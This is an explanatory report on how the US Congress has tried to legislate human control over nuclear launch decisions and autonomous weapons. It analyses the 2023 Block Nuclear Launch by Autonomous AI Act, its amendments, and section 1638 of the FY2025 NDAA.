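# How the US Congress has tried to legislate human control over nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

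## Who controls nuclear launch and autonomous weapons today, and what Congress can do about it

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have tried to require by law that a person, not a machine, decide when the United States launches a nuclear weapon or uses lethal force. The president alone orders a nuclear launch, and a chain of command that dates from the Cold War carries out the order. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War by the Trump administration) issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets the rules for conventional weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. In both cases, the rule that keeps a human in charge comes mainly from the executive branch, which can change it. Congress has so far enacted a policy statement on nuclear launch and some reporting requirements on autonomous weapons, but has mostly avoided binding limits.

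### From warning to launch

A nuclear launch in response to an attack would begin with sensor data. Radars, satellites and processing systems provide the warning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), a short briefing for members of Congress. Software is already indispensable to this step because computers turn radar and infrared signals into missile tracks and predicted impact points. Officers on watch then judge whether the warning is real.

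If there appears to be an attack, or an event nobody can explain, the president joins an emergency call with senior advisers, among them the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's current account, these advisers assess the incoming attack and explain the president's options. A military aide stays close to the president with the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president picks a plan or, if time allows, asks US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare another. He proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes that he reportedly carries on a card, the "biscuit". He then sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and STRATCOM readies the weapons.

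Crews take the last step in a launch, after receiving the order as a coded message and checking it against codes in their own safes. In an underground control center for Minuteman missiles, two officers must agree that the message is valid and turn their keys together, and normally a second center must do the same before any missile launches. On submarines, several officers share the equivalent steps. These are the clearest examples of positive human action, the legislation's term for a deliberate step by a person without which a presidential nuclear order cannot be carried out.

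Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the US coast in about half that time. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that, after subtracting time for the mechanical steps, the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide. This deadline applies only if the United States wants to fire before the attack lands. The president can also wait, because US submarines might survive an attack and bombers can take off early.

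The president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of his military advisers or Congress, and neither can overrule him. General Mark Milley, when he chaired the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Officers must obey legal orders from competent authority, as General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, has written. The Congressional Research Service's assessment is that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

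The source of this sole authority affects what Congress can do about it. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, first set down in 1948 in the National Security Council document NSC-30. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that past reforms, and sole authority itself, were meant to stop rogue commanders and mistakes in silos or on submarines. They protect against a launch without the president, but some members of Congress want to restrict the president too, for instance with bills against the first use of nuclear weapons. A law that only keeps a human in the loop would leave his authority as it is.

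Software could take over a human's part at any of these stages by declaring an attack real, ranking the president's options, passing on the order, or doing the missile crew's job. So far, artificial intelligence (AI) has a modest role in the nuclear chain. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Department of Defense is working on uses such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but that nuclear AI in general has lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The question of AI's role is becoming more pressing as the command network is modernized. Some people who oppose automated launch still support using AI as an adviser. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the department should use language models to study how conflicts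 escalate, but that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

It is harder to legislate about the advice a president receives than about who can launch a nuclear weapon. People tend to defer to automated systems, a habit researchers call automation bias, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that this can reduce a human decision-maker to an observer. A president with eight minutes to decide and a single machine-generated assessment would still formally be in control. During the Cold War the United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack. In 1979 a training scenario got into the computers of the North American warning center and appeared to show a massive Soviet strike. Officers recognized the error because the radars and satellites themselves showed nothing.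 Some analysts conclude from such episodes that the United States should give up the option of launching promptly. Others reply that a president can always wait for better information and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack.

### What became of the 2022 promise

The main executive commitment to human control over nuclear weapons is one sentence in the Nuclear Posture Review, the statement of nuclear policy that the Biden administration published in October 2022. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop", without exception, for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warning and advice that reach the president, and "executing" covers the transmission of the order and the work of the crews. The statement that Congress enacted for fiscal year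 2025 is narrower, since its principle of positive human action concerns only execution.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a former White House official describes the sentence as a first among the five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes. But Britain had published a similar pledge that June, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

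After the change of administration, it was unclear for a while whether the promise still held. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators that he planned no formal posture review and thought the declaratory policy of the first Trump term "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). That policy dates from 2018, four years before the promise was written. Then in May 2026 the administration submitted a national report to the NPT's review conference, promising to "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'", both while the president is being informed and when the forces carry out his decision to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association reads this as a reaffirmation, and that seems right. But the new wording omits "all actions critical to", which had made it clear that the promise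 covered each important step and not only the process as a whole. It is unknown whether the omission was deliberate.

The present administration has kept the promise, in slightly shorter form and in a diplomatic report rather than a posture review, but it could still revise it. The Department of Defense is conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that Colby has spoken of a "relook at the employment guidance", which deals with the responsibilities of STRATCOM's commander and the authorities of the secretary of defense. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked on 24 November for a classified briefing on the review, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth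 on administration's tactical nuclear plans*.

The administration has been unwilling to turn its promise into an international rule. In November 2025 the United States voted in a UN committee against a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems that called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. On a companion resolution about military AI in general, the US delegation objected to the prospect of "a global governance regime" for the technology. In 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says it is unclear whether either country has acted on this.

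### Autonomous weapons and the loop

The Department of Defense classifies conventional weapons first by who selects the target. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Terms such as "human in the loop" describe the same distinction by the operator's role.

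A human is in the loop when a person must choose the target and authorize the attack before the weapon can strike. The Javelin anti-tank missile is semi-autonomous because a soldier finds the tank, locks on and fires, even though the missile then steers itself to the target.

With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx gun on Navy ships. In automatic mode, it detects an incoming missile by radar and opens fire faster than a sailor could give the command, but the crew can still stop it.

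When a human is out of the loop, no one is able or present to intervene after the weapon is activated. Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries a warhead, flies to an area, circles in search of radar signals and dives on the source. Its crew decides when and where to send it, and its sensor determines which radar it hits.

None of this requires modern AI. Phalanx entered service around 1980 and Harpy in the 1990s, so a law against autonomous weapons would cover the Navy's own defenses unless it included an exception. Decision-support software falls outside the definition because it recommends targets or plans but never fires. The Department of Defense has already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran, according to Scharre and Depp. Even specialists don't agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions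 Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats this as a critical gap at a time when the department is pushing AI into its weapons.

### Judgment and control

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sends some systems to senior officials for review, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The word "appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgment a given weapon needs. The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement, so the judgment may come well before the attack, when a commander decides to release the weapon in a certain place against a certain kind of target.

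"Meaningful human control" is stricter, at least as Markey, Merkley and two fellow senators defined it in the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023). Their definition requires human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use. The bill applied this test only to nuclear launch, but trying it on the conventional examples shows how the two phrases differ. A commander who sends a Harpy against air defenses chooses the time and the place, and the department could well find that level of judgment appropriate. The same attack fails the senators' definition because the drone selects the radar. Javelin passes, but Phalanx is a harder case because the senators did not define "control", and the answer depends on whether the power to stop the gun counts as control of it.

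That gap is a reason for caution about the stricter phrase. Authors define it differently, and Russia told the United Nations in 2024 that it opposed using the term in international agreements because the term has no clear meaning in international law. But in a statute, the choice between the phrases decides which weapons the department may field, and the department wants to field more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

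### How a proposal becomes law

Members of Congress try to pass most of their proposals on nuclear launch and autonomous weapons as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. They do this because Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, while few stand-alone bills on weapons policy ever get a vote.

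The work starts in the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. Each holds a markup, where members amend a draft bill and vote to send it on, and publishes a report with its bill. The Senate committee finished marking up its fiscal year 2027 bill, S. 4784, on 10 June 2026. The House committee's bill is H.R. 8800.

Each full chamber can then amend its bill on the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee, which the majority controls, usually decides which amendments get a vote. In the Senate, most successful amendments pass in packages to which no senator objects. Because the two chambers never produce the same text, negotiators from both have to write a compromise. They sometimes do this in a formal conference committee, but in most recent years the leaders of the armed services committees have done it in private talks. Negotiators can remove a clause that one chamber approved without holding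 a public vote. Both chambers then vote on the compromise, and the president signs or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds majority in each chamber, as it did when President Trump vetoed the 2021 act.

Only that last text is law. Clauses in committee bills, or in bills that only one chamber has passed, are not binding. As of 4 December 2026, the act for 2027 was still under negotiation.

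Even a signed NDAA provides no money. It authorizes programs, but the funding comes from a separate appropriation, which other committees write. In late 2026 Congress had not settled the 2027 defense appropriation either, and the White House was asking for exceptions in the next stopgap funding bill.

The table ranks the tools by legal force, from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What it can compel | Example |
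|---|---|---|
| Sense of Congress | Nothing; it records an opinion | Clause in the 2023 nuclear launch bill that AI should not make launch decisions (never became law) |
| Statement of policy | Usually nothing directly, for lack of a command, deadline or penalty | Nuclear statement in the NDAA for 2025 (law) |
| Request in a committee report | Not law, though officials usually comply with the committees that write their next bill | Senate committee's call for a briefing on nuclear and space risk reduction (committee report for 2027) |
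| Reporting duty in statute | Information; the policy itself stays as it was | Annual briefings on the US strategic posture in the NDAA for 2026 (law) |
| Codified policy or direct mandate | Conduct, until Congress passes a new law | No fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles on deployment, in the NDAA for 2026 (law) |
| Funding ban | An end to spending on a stated purpose | Ban on money for autonomous nuclear launch in the 2023 bill (never became law) |
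| Appropriation | A program's existence, since without money it stops | Annual defense appropriations act |

The missile mandate, which the Arms Control Association listed among the provisions of the 2026 act, sets a number the executive must meet and has no end date. It shows that Congress is willing to bind the president on nuclear forces when enough members agree on the aim.

This ranking is based on legal form, and a provision's wording can change where it ranks. If Congress codified "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it, no later secretary of defense could drop the phrase, but the department could keep approving the same weapons. Congress sometimes strengthens a reporting requirement by withholding part of an office's budget until the report arrives.

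## Banning the use of federal funds for an autonomous nuclear launch

In April 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 in the House. Senator Edward Markey led the companion bill in the Senate. The bill would have used a funding ban, one of the strongest tools available to Congress, to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023) quoted Buck, who accepted many military uses of AI but called its use to deploy nuclear weapons without a human chain of command "reckless, dangerous". Congress never enacted the bill. How much it would have prevented depends on small choices of wording in its text.

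### What the bill would have banned

Most of the bill consists of findings, which are facts and authorities the sponsors listed to support their proposal. They cited the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop, the Department of Defense's manual on the law of war, and a report in which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School argued that robots lack the compassion to treat people humanely. They also said that a large nuclear war would kill millions of people and ruin harvests. Findings can help officials and courts interpret a law, but they impose no legal requirements.

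Two of the authorities the sponsors quoted are poorly suited to the bill. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose passage on the indiscriminate "placement" of weapons comes from its protocol on mines and booby traps. The other is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up in the NDAA for 2019. The commission wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorize nuclear use, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. These are diplomatic steps that don't require a statute.

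A sense of Congress follows the bill's findings. It states that autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects civilians in war, and that artificial intelligence should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Musto (2023), in *Massachusetts Democrat calls for legislation to keep artificial intelligence away from nuclear*, similarly described the whole bill as a prohibition on AI making launch decisions.

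The clause with legal force is narrower. In both the House bill and the U.S. Senate version, it bars the government from spending or committing federal money, in any fiscal year, to use an autonomous weapon system that is "not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets in order to launch one.

The bill uses the definition of an autonomous weapon system in Directive 3000.09 "as in effect on the date of the enactment", so a later secretary of defense could not get around the law by rewriting the directive. This wording also makes up for an outdated reference in the Senate findings, which cite the 2012 directive although the Defense Department had replaced it in January 2023. The bill defines meaningful human control strictly but does not specify which human must have it, so the president's own decision could satisfy the requirement.

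The clause's heading refers to deploying nuclear weapons, but the clause itself applies to money spent to "use" an autonomous system. It does not mention research, testing, purchase or installation. Read literally, it would have let the department build an autonomous launch system and keep it ready, as long as nobody put it into operation. A lawyer could argue, though, that connecting such a system to live missiles already counts as using it. The sponsors could have removed the doubt by adding "develop" and "deploy".

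### How a funding ban binds officials

Under the Constitution, the government can spend money only as Congress has provided by law. A funding ban forbids spending that money on a particular purpose. Budget staff, contracting officers and lawyers have to confirm that money is available for a purpose before they commit it, so they will usually stop a program manager who tries to buy something that Congress has banned. Officials who certify illegal payments can be personally liable for them.

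Violating a funding ban can also bring penalties under the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend or commit more money than Congress has made available. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reasons that when Congress bans spending on a purpose, the amount available for it is zero, so any spending breaks the act. The agency must then report the violation to the president and Congress. Employees can be disciplined or fired, and anyone who breaks the act knowingly and willfully can be fined up to $5,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. Prosecutions are extremely rare. The Justice Department has read the act more narrowly than GAO when a ban is not part of an appropriations act, so the penalties would have been less certain under a stand-alone law like the 2023 bill.

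In 2014 the Obama administration sent five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier. Congress had barred the use of defense money for such transfers unless it received 30 days' notice, which the administration did not give. After the transfer, GAO concluded that the Department of Defense had violated both the ban and the Antideficiency Act. The department disagreed, and prosecutors brought no charges.

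Enforcing the ban after a nuclear launch would be even harder. The government would already have paid for the missile, the warhead and the silo, and the remaining costs would be little more than the pay of the people on duty. A GAO opinion or a $5,000 fine would be useless after a nuclear exchange. Software cannot violate the Antideficiency Act, so the offender would be whoever activated the system. A funding ban could therefore work only by making officials refuse to build or connect an autonomous launcher. The word "use" leaves it unclear whether the ban covers those steps.

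Still, there are reasons to regulate a launch through spending limits. Control of spending is Congress's least disputed power over the military, and the department already has staff who check every purchase against such limits. A criminal ban on autonomous launch would have needed a new enforcement system, and enforcement would have come just as late.

### Five ways to use AI in the nuclear chain

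The sponsors most clearly had in mind an automatic retaliation system, which would detect nuclear explosions or the loss of contact with the country's leaders and fire the missiles by itself. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, known in the West as "Dead Hand", reportedly came close to this but left the last step to a small crew. A fully automatic version fails the test of meaningful human control because no human controls when the missiles launch.

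But the bill applies that test only to autonomous weapon systems, which by definition both select and engage targets. If war planners have already assigned a target to every missile, the machine decides only when to fire, so a lawyer who wanted to permit the system could call it semi-autonomous. Most officials would probably have rejected this reading, since the bill's title refers to exactly such a launch. The loophole exists only because the sponsors borrowed a definition written for weapons that search for their own targets.

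The ban would not have affected AI that analyzes radar and satellite data for officers on watch, because warning software is not a weapon and neither selects nor engages a target. Money for it would have remained available even if the officers had no time to check its conclusions. Here the ban was much weaker than the 2022 promise that the sponsors quoted, which also covers actions critical to "informing" the president. A president who believed a false warning from the software could have ordered a launch without breaching the ban.

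The bill would also have allowed software that ranks attack options for the president, as decision support. The president would still choose the option, and the bill sets no standard for how well he must understand the ranking or how long he must consider it. The sponsors' opinion that AI should not make launch decisions comes closer to addressing automation bias, but it has no legal force.

Whether the ban covers AI that selects nuclear targets depends on whether the software is part of the weapon. Suppose a bomber released a nuclear-armed drone that searched for mobile missile launchers and chose one to attack. The drone would be an autonomous weapon system without human control over target selection, and the ban would clearly apply. Suppose instead that planning software at STRATCOM chose the targets, and crews loaded them into ordinary missiles without anyone reviewing the choice. Humans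 would have given up control of target selection here too, but planning software never fires, so it is not an autonomous weapon system under the directive. The sponsors banned spending to "select or engage" targets, but they relied on a definition that requires a system to select *and* engage them, which excludes most target-planning software from the ban.

The bill would have allowed AI to transmit an authenticated order as long as a person gave the order, because the software would only carry the president's decision from the Pentagon to the missile crews. The same reasoning would allow more than the sponsors may have wanted. If the software also did the crews' work, so that a valid presidential order fired the missiles directly, the president would still have controlled the target, time, location and manner of use, and the bill does not require a second person. It would have stopped a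 machine from starting a nuclear war, but it would probably have let machines replace the officers who turn the keys. The principle of positive human action in the NDAA for 2025 addresses that step.

### The bill and its amendments in Congress

Lieu's bill had 20 Democratic and 5 Republican co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a page in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science legislation. Markey's three co-sponsors were Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders, so the Senate version had no Republican co-sponsors. The House bill went to the committees on Armed Services and Foreign Affairs. The Senate referred Markey's bill to its Armed Services Committee on 1 May 2023, and neither bill got any further.

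The sponsors then tried to add the idea to larger defense bills. Lieu wrote three texts for this purpose within about ten weeks. All three use the phrase "meaningful human control," but they differ in substance.

| Text (2023) | Legal form | What it covers | Defines human control? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone bill, April | Funding ban | Launch or targeting by an autonomous weapon system | Yes | Every fiscal year |
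| NDAA amendment, late June | Duty on the secretary of defense | Launch of any nuclear weapon | Yes | No end date |
| Same amendment, revised 10 July | Duty on the secretary of defense | Launch of any nuclear weapon | No | No end date |
| Defense appropriations amendment, September | Funding ban | Launch of any nuclear weapon | No | Money in that year's act only |

The June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), would have required the secretary of defense to ensure that every nuclear launch needs meaningful human control. It was in some ways better than the bill because it did not depend on the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, so an automatic retaliation system with pre-assigned targets would have clearly violated it. It also gave the secretary a continuing duty, which Congress could have asked about at any hearing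 without waiting for a launch.

Lieu then removed the definition of human control. The revision the House printed on 10 July is a single sentence that would have let the department decide what "meaningful" meant, as it already does with "appropriate" in Directive 3000.09. The shorter text may have been easier for more members to accept, but it was also much weaker.

Kasperowicz (2023) reported for Fox News, in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*, that two Republicans, Juan Ciscomani and Zachary Nunn, backed the amendment along with four Democrats besides Lieu. The amendment still had to get past the Rules Committee. According to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2670, National Defense Authorization Act* (2023), the committee reviewed a record number of proposals for the 2024 act, more than 1,500, and its first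 rule allowed votes on 290 of them.

The list of amendments in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 2670* does not include Lieu's proposal or a related one by Stephen Lynch, which would have required the department to follow the Biden administration's declaration on military AI. Buck got a vote on a different AI amendment, which dealt with fragmentation among the department's AI offices. The committee cleared 80 more amendments for the floor a day later, according to the Congressional Record, while Democrats accused hard-line Republicans of holding up the bill to get votes on abortion and other social issues. Congress passed the 2024 act without Lieu's requirement.

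In the Senate, Markey filed more than a dozen amendments to the NDAA in July, and Musto reported that one of them drew on the 2023 bill. It did not become law.

Lieu's September amendment to the defense appropriations bill, *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), would have barred the use of the act's funds to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. House rules generally let members limit spending in an appropriations bill but not write new policy into it, which probably explains why the amendment was one sentence long and had no definitions.

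The House Rules Committee's first rule for this bill (*H.R. 4365*) allowed votes on about 20 other spending bans, on subjects from cluster munitions to mask mandates, but not on Lieu's. It also allowed a vote on an extra $5 million for modernizing nuclear command, control and communications. The committee later issued a new rule with its own list of amendments, but Lieu's ban never became law.

Both stand-alone bills expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025. Shortly before, Congress had enacted its narrower policy statement in the NDAA for 2025. The Senate's defense bill for 2027 has its own nuclear clause.

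Some web pages give the impression that the 2023 bill was once law. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI legislation, uses the phrase "proposed and/or enacted" and lists the document as now defunct, which a reader could take to mean that a law has lapsed. The word "Act" in the title adds to the confusion, but members of Congress routinely use it for bills that have not had a vote.

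### Would a ban add anything?

One objection is that the ban forbids something nobody in the government plans to do. Musto described the bill as codifying a rule the Pentagon already had. Kasperowicz wrote that senior military leaders say they already follow the principle of human control, but his evidence was weak. It came from AI advisers at Central Command, who said humans would have the final say in tactical decisions. Central Command runs operations in the Middle East and has no responsibility for nuclear forces. The 2022 promise and its restatement in 2026 are much better evidence that the policy exists. If that policy is secure, a statute adds only legal risk.

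The sponsors answer that the executive branch can change its policy without asking Congress. One of their findings later became an example. It quoted a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons from the declaration on military AI that the State Department published in February 2023, and the department dropped that sentence from a revised version that November. The Biden administration kept its own promise, so US practice did not change, but the public commitment was removed without Congress having a say. A president would need majorities in both chambers to undo a statute.

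This is a good argument for putting the promise into law, but the 2023 bill would have protected only part of that promise. A future administration could have complied with the funding ban and still let software take over the warning process or the work of the missile crews. The June amendment might not have prevented this either, because it also did not specify who had to exercise human control.

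A few people oppose a ban because they want to keep the option of automatic retaliation. American defense scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system with responses decided in advance. Such a system might deter an enemy who hoped to kill the country's leaders before they could give an order. The case for it depends on how likely that attack is to succeed. If enough submarines survive and someone with authority can still reach them, the United States can retaliate without risking a mistaken launch by a machine.

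The 2023 bill would have left useful software for warning and communications alone, as the cases above show. Others might still worry that a ban would interfere with such software, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ban is redundant, since a law that only repeated current policy would not forbid anything the policy allows. The objection is stronger against the versions without a definition. A department lawyer would then have to decide whether humans were still in meaningful control if software filtered radar tracks or rerouted a launch order around a destroyed relay. Officials who could face penalties for a wrong answer tend to be cautious, and their caution could delay improvements that would give a president better information or a few more minutes to think.

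Congress could address this concern by exempting software that only warns, advises or carries messages. The exemption would make the ban easier for the department to accept, but it would also confirm in law that a president could base a launch decision entirely on a machine's assessment.

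## Statements of policy and what they can compel

Congress enacted its policy statement on nuclear launch as section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024. Representative Lieu's 2023 bill would have cut off money for an autonomous launch, but section 1638 only declares a policy and doesn't require a report to Congress. Its effect on a real decision about automation would depend on a few words that House and Senate negotiators changed late in 2024.

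### What the section contains

According to the copy in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the section has two parts. Subsection (a), a sense of Congress, says that the "considered use" of AI could help secure strategic communications and early warning networks, make war planning more efficient and so reduce collateral damage, and improve the computer models that help keep old warheads reliable. It also says that "particular care must be taken" so that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. The policy statement that follows uses the weaker verb "should", although it carries more legal weight than the sense of Congress.

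Congress praised AI as a way to secure early-warning networks, which is largely a matter of cybersecurity. The section neither endorses nor discourages software that judges whether a radar track is a real missile.

Subsection (b) is a statement of US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions ..." on nuclear use.

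The first weakness of the statement of policy is the word "should". Drafters who want to bind an agency usually write "shall" or "may not", and courts generally read "should" as advice. The House used firmer language elsewhere in the same bill. Its clause on intercontinental missiles barred the Department of Defense from spending 2025 money to reduce the deployed force below 400 and added that the department "may not otherwise take any action" to do so.

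The word "compromise" in Section 1638 allows the department to use AI anywhere in the nuclear system as long as the safeguards end up no weaker than before. The section does not name anyone to judge whether that condition is met, so the department would judge its own work.

Congress did not define "nuclear safeguards", but it probably meant the department's own safety rules, which have long required "positive measures" to prevent an accidental or unauthorized launch. The phrase "positive human actions" may come from the same vocabulary. In arms control, "nuclear safeguards" usually means international inspections that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, but that meaning makes no sense next to "command authorities".

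Of the three items, the principle of positive human actions does the most to protect human control, because an officer who only watches a screen and could press "cancel" would not satisfy it. Congress assumed the principle already existed and declared that AI should not erode it, but did not order anyone to keep a human step in the launch sequence. If a later administration cut the number of human steps from several to one, officials could argue that the principle was intact.

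### How the wording changed

Section 1627 of the U.S. Congress' *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, as the House passed it in June 2024, makes it US policy to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The provision started as one sentence in the House Armed Services Committee's bill and did not change on the floor. The committee approved that bill 57 to 1, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2024).

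Section 1627 repeats the promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost word for word, without its opening "in all cases", and doesn't mention artificial intelligence. *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), published that autumn by the law firm Akin, lists the AI provisions of both chambers' bills but does not include section 1627.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill had no equivalent to the House clause, and the full Senate never passed its own bill that year. Negotiators can easily drop a clause that appears in only one of the two texts, but they kept this one and changed "human in the loop" to "positive human actions", as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2024) notes. The House passed the compromise by 281 votes to 140. The National Law Review reported that the compromise left out a number of other AI bills, including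 the CREATE AI Act, which would have made a national AI research resource permanent.

| | House bill, section 1627 | Enacted act, section 1638 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Statement of policy | Sense of Congress |
| Technology covered | Any | Artificial intelligence only |
| Standard | "Maintain" a human in the loop | AI "should not compromise" safeguards |
| Warning and advice to the president | Covered, if critical | Not in the policy statement |
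| Carrying out the president's order | Every critical action | The principle of positive human actions |
| Checking that an order is genuine | Covered, if critical | Named explicitly |
| Duty, deadline, report or penalty | None | None |

The most important word dropped from the enacted policy statement is "informing", because the statement covers only what happens after the president has decided. A false alarm or a persuasive but wrong recommendation would do its damage before then. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, retired general Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that software that combines many sources of data "may create false confidence" in what leaders think they know.

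Section 1638 is also limited to artificial intelligence, while the House sentence would have applied to any machine. A launcher that fires when a fixed set of sensors trips would have violated the House sentence, however simple its software. Because section 1638 does not define artificial intelligence, a department lawyer could argue that it does not cover fixed-rule automation.

The new text is better in two respects. It includes the validation of messages from command authorities, which is where a forged presidential order would do harm. It also uses "positive human actions", which is more concrete than "in the loop", a phrase officials sometimes stretch to include a person who only supervises. The negotiators could have written a stronger text than either version by putting the new phrase into the old sentence.

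Neither chamber held a separate vote on the change. One plausible reason for the new wording is that US Strategic Command wanted room to use the technology. General Anthony Cotton, who then led the command, outlined a vision for AI in the nuclear enterprise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, two days after Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*. He spoke in mid-November, about three weeks before the compromise text appeared. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't show that the command asked for the change.

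### Who lobbied for it

The fullest public account of the lobbying comes from Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode says that it "helped develop key aspects" of section 1638, worked with the offices of both armed services committees, and led a coalition of former defense officials, former National Security Council staff, arms control experts, AI safety researchers and civil society groups. It credits Senator Markey and Representatives Lieu and Sara Jacobs with championing the provision in Congress.

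Encode is claiming credit in its own press release, so the claim deserves some caution. All of the section's language about AI appeared between the House bill and the compromise, which fits part of the claim, since Encode is a group concerned with AI. But Encode does not identify the words it proposed, or mention that the House had already passed a broader sentence and that two of its three champions had spent 2023 trying to get a funding ban. Of the three, only Jacobs sat on a committee that wrote the bill.

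Encode also describes the result as stronger than it is, saying that the measure "ensures" that final authorization stays under human control and allows AI in early warning "while maintaining human judgment". Other descriptions go equally far. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* presents section 1638 as a directive that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", a phrase that does not appear in the section. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reported that the clause would require "positive human action". These readings could do some harm if members of Congress come to believe that the law already contains the requirement Lieu and Markey failed to pass.

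### What courts do with this kind of language

Congress can express an opinion by passing a free-standing resolution in one or both chambers or by including the opinion in a bill, as Davis (2019) explains in the Congressional Research Service report *“Sense of” Resolutions and Provisions*. Section 1638 passed both chambers and the president signed it, so it is formally part of the law, but that doesn't settle whether it requires anyone to do anything. The 2016 edition of the report (Congressional Research Service, 2016) states that sense-of-Congress proposals "have no force in law".

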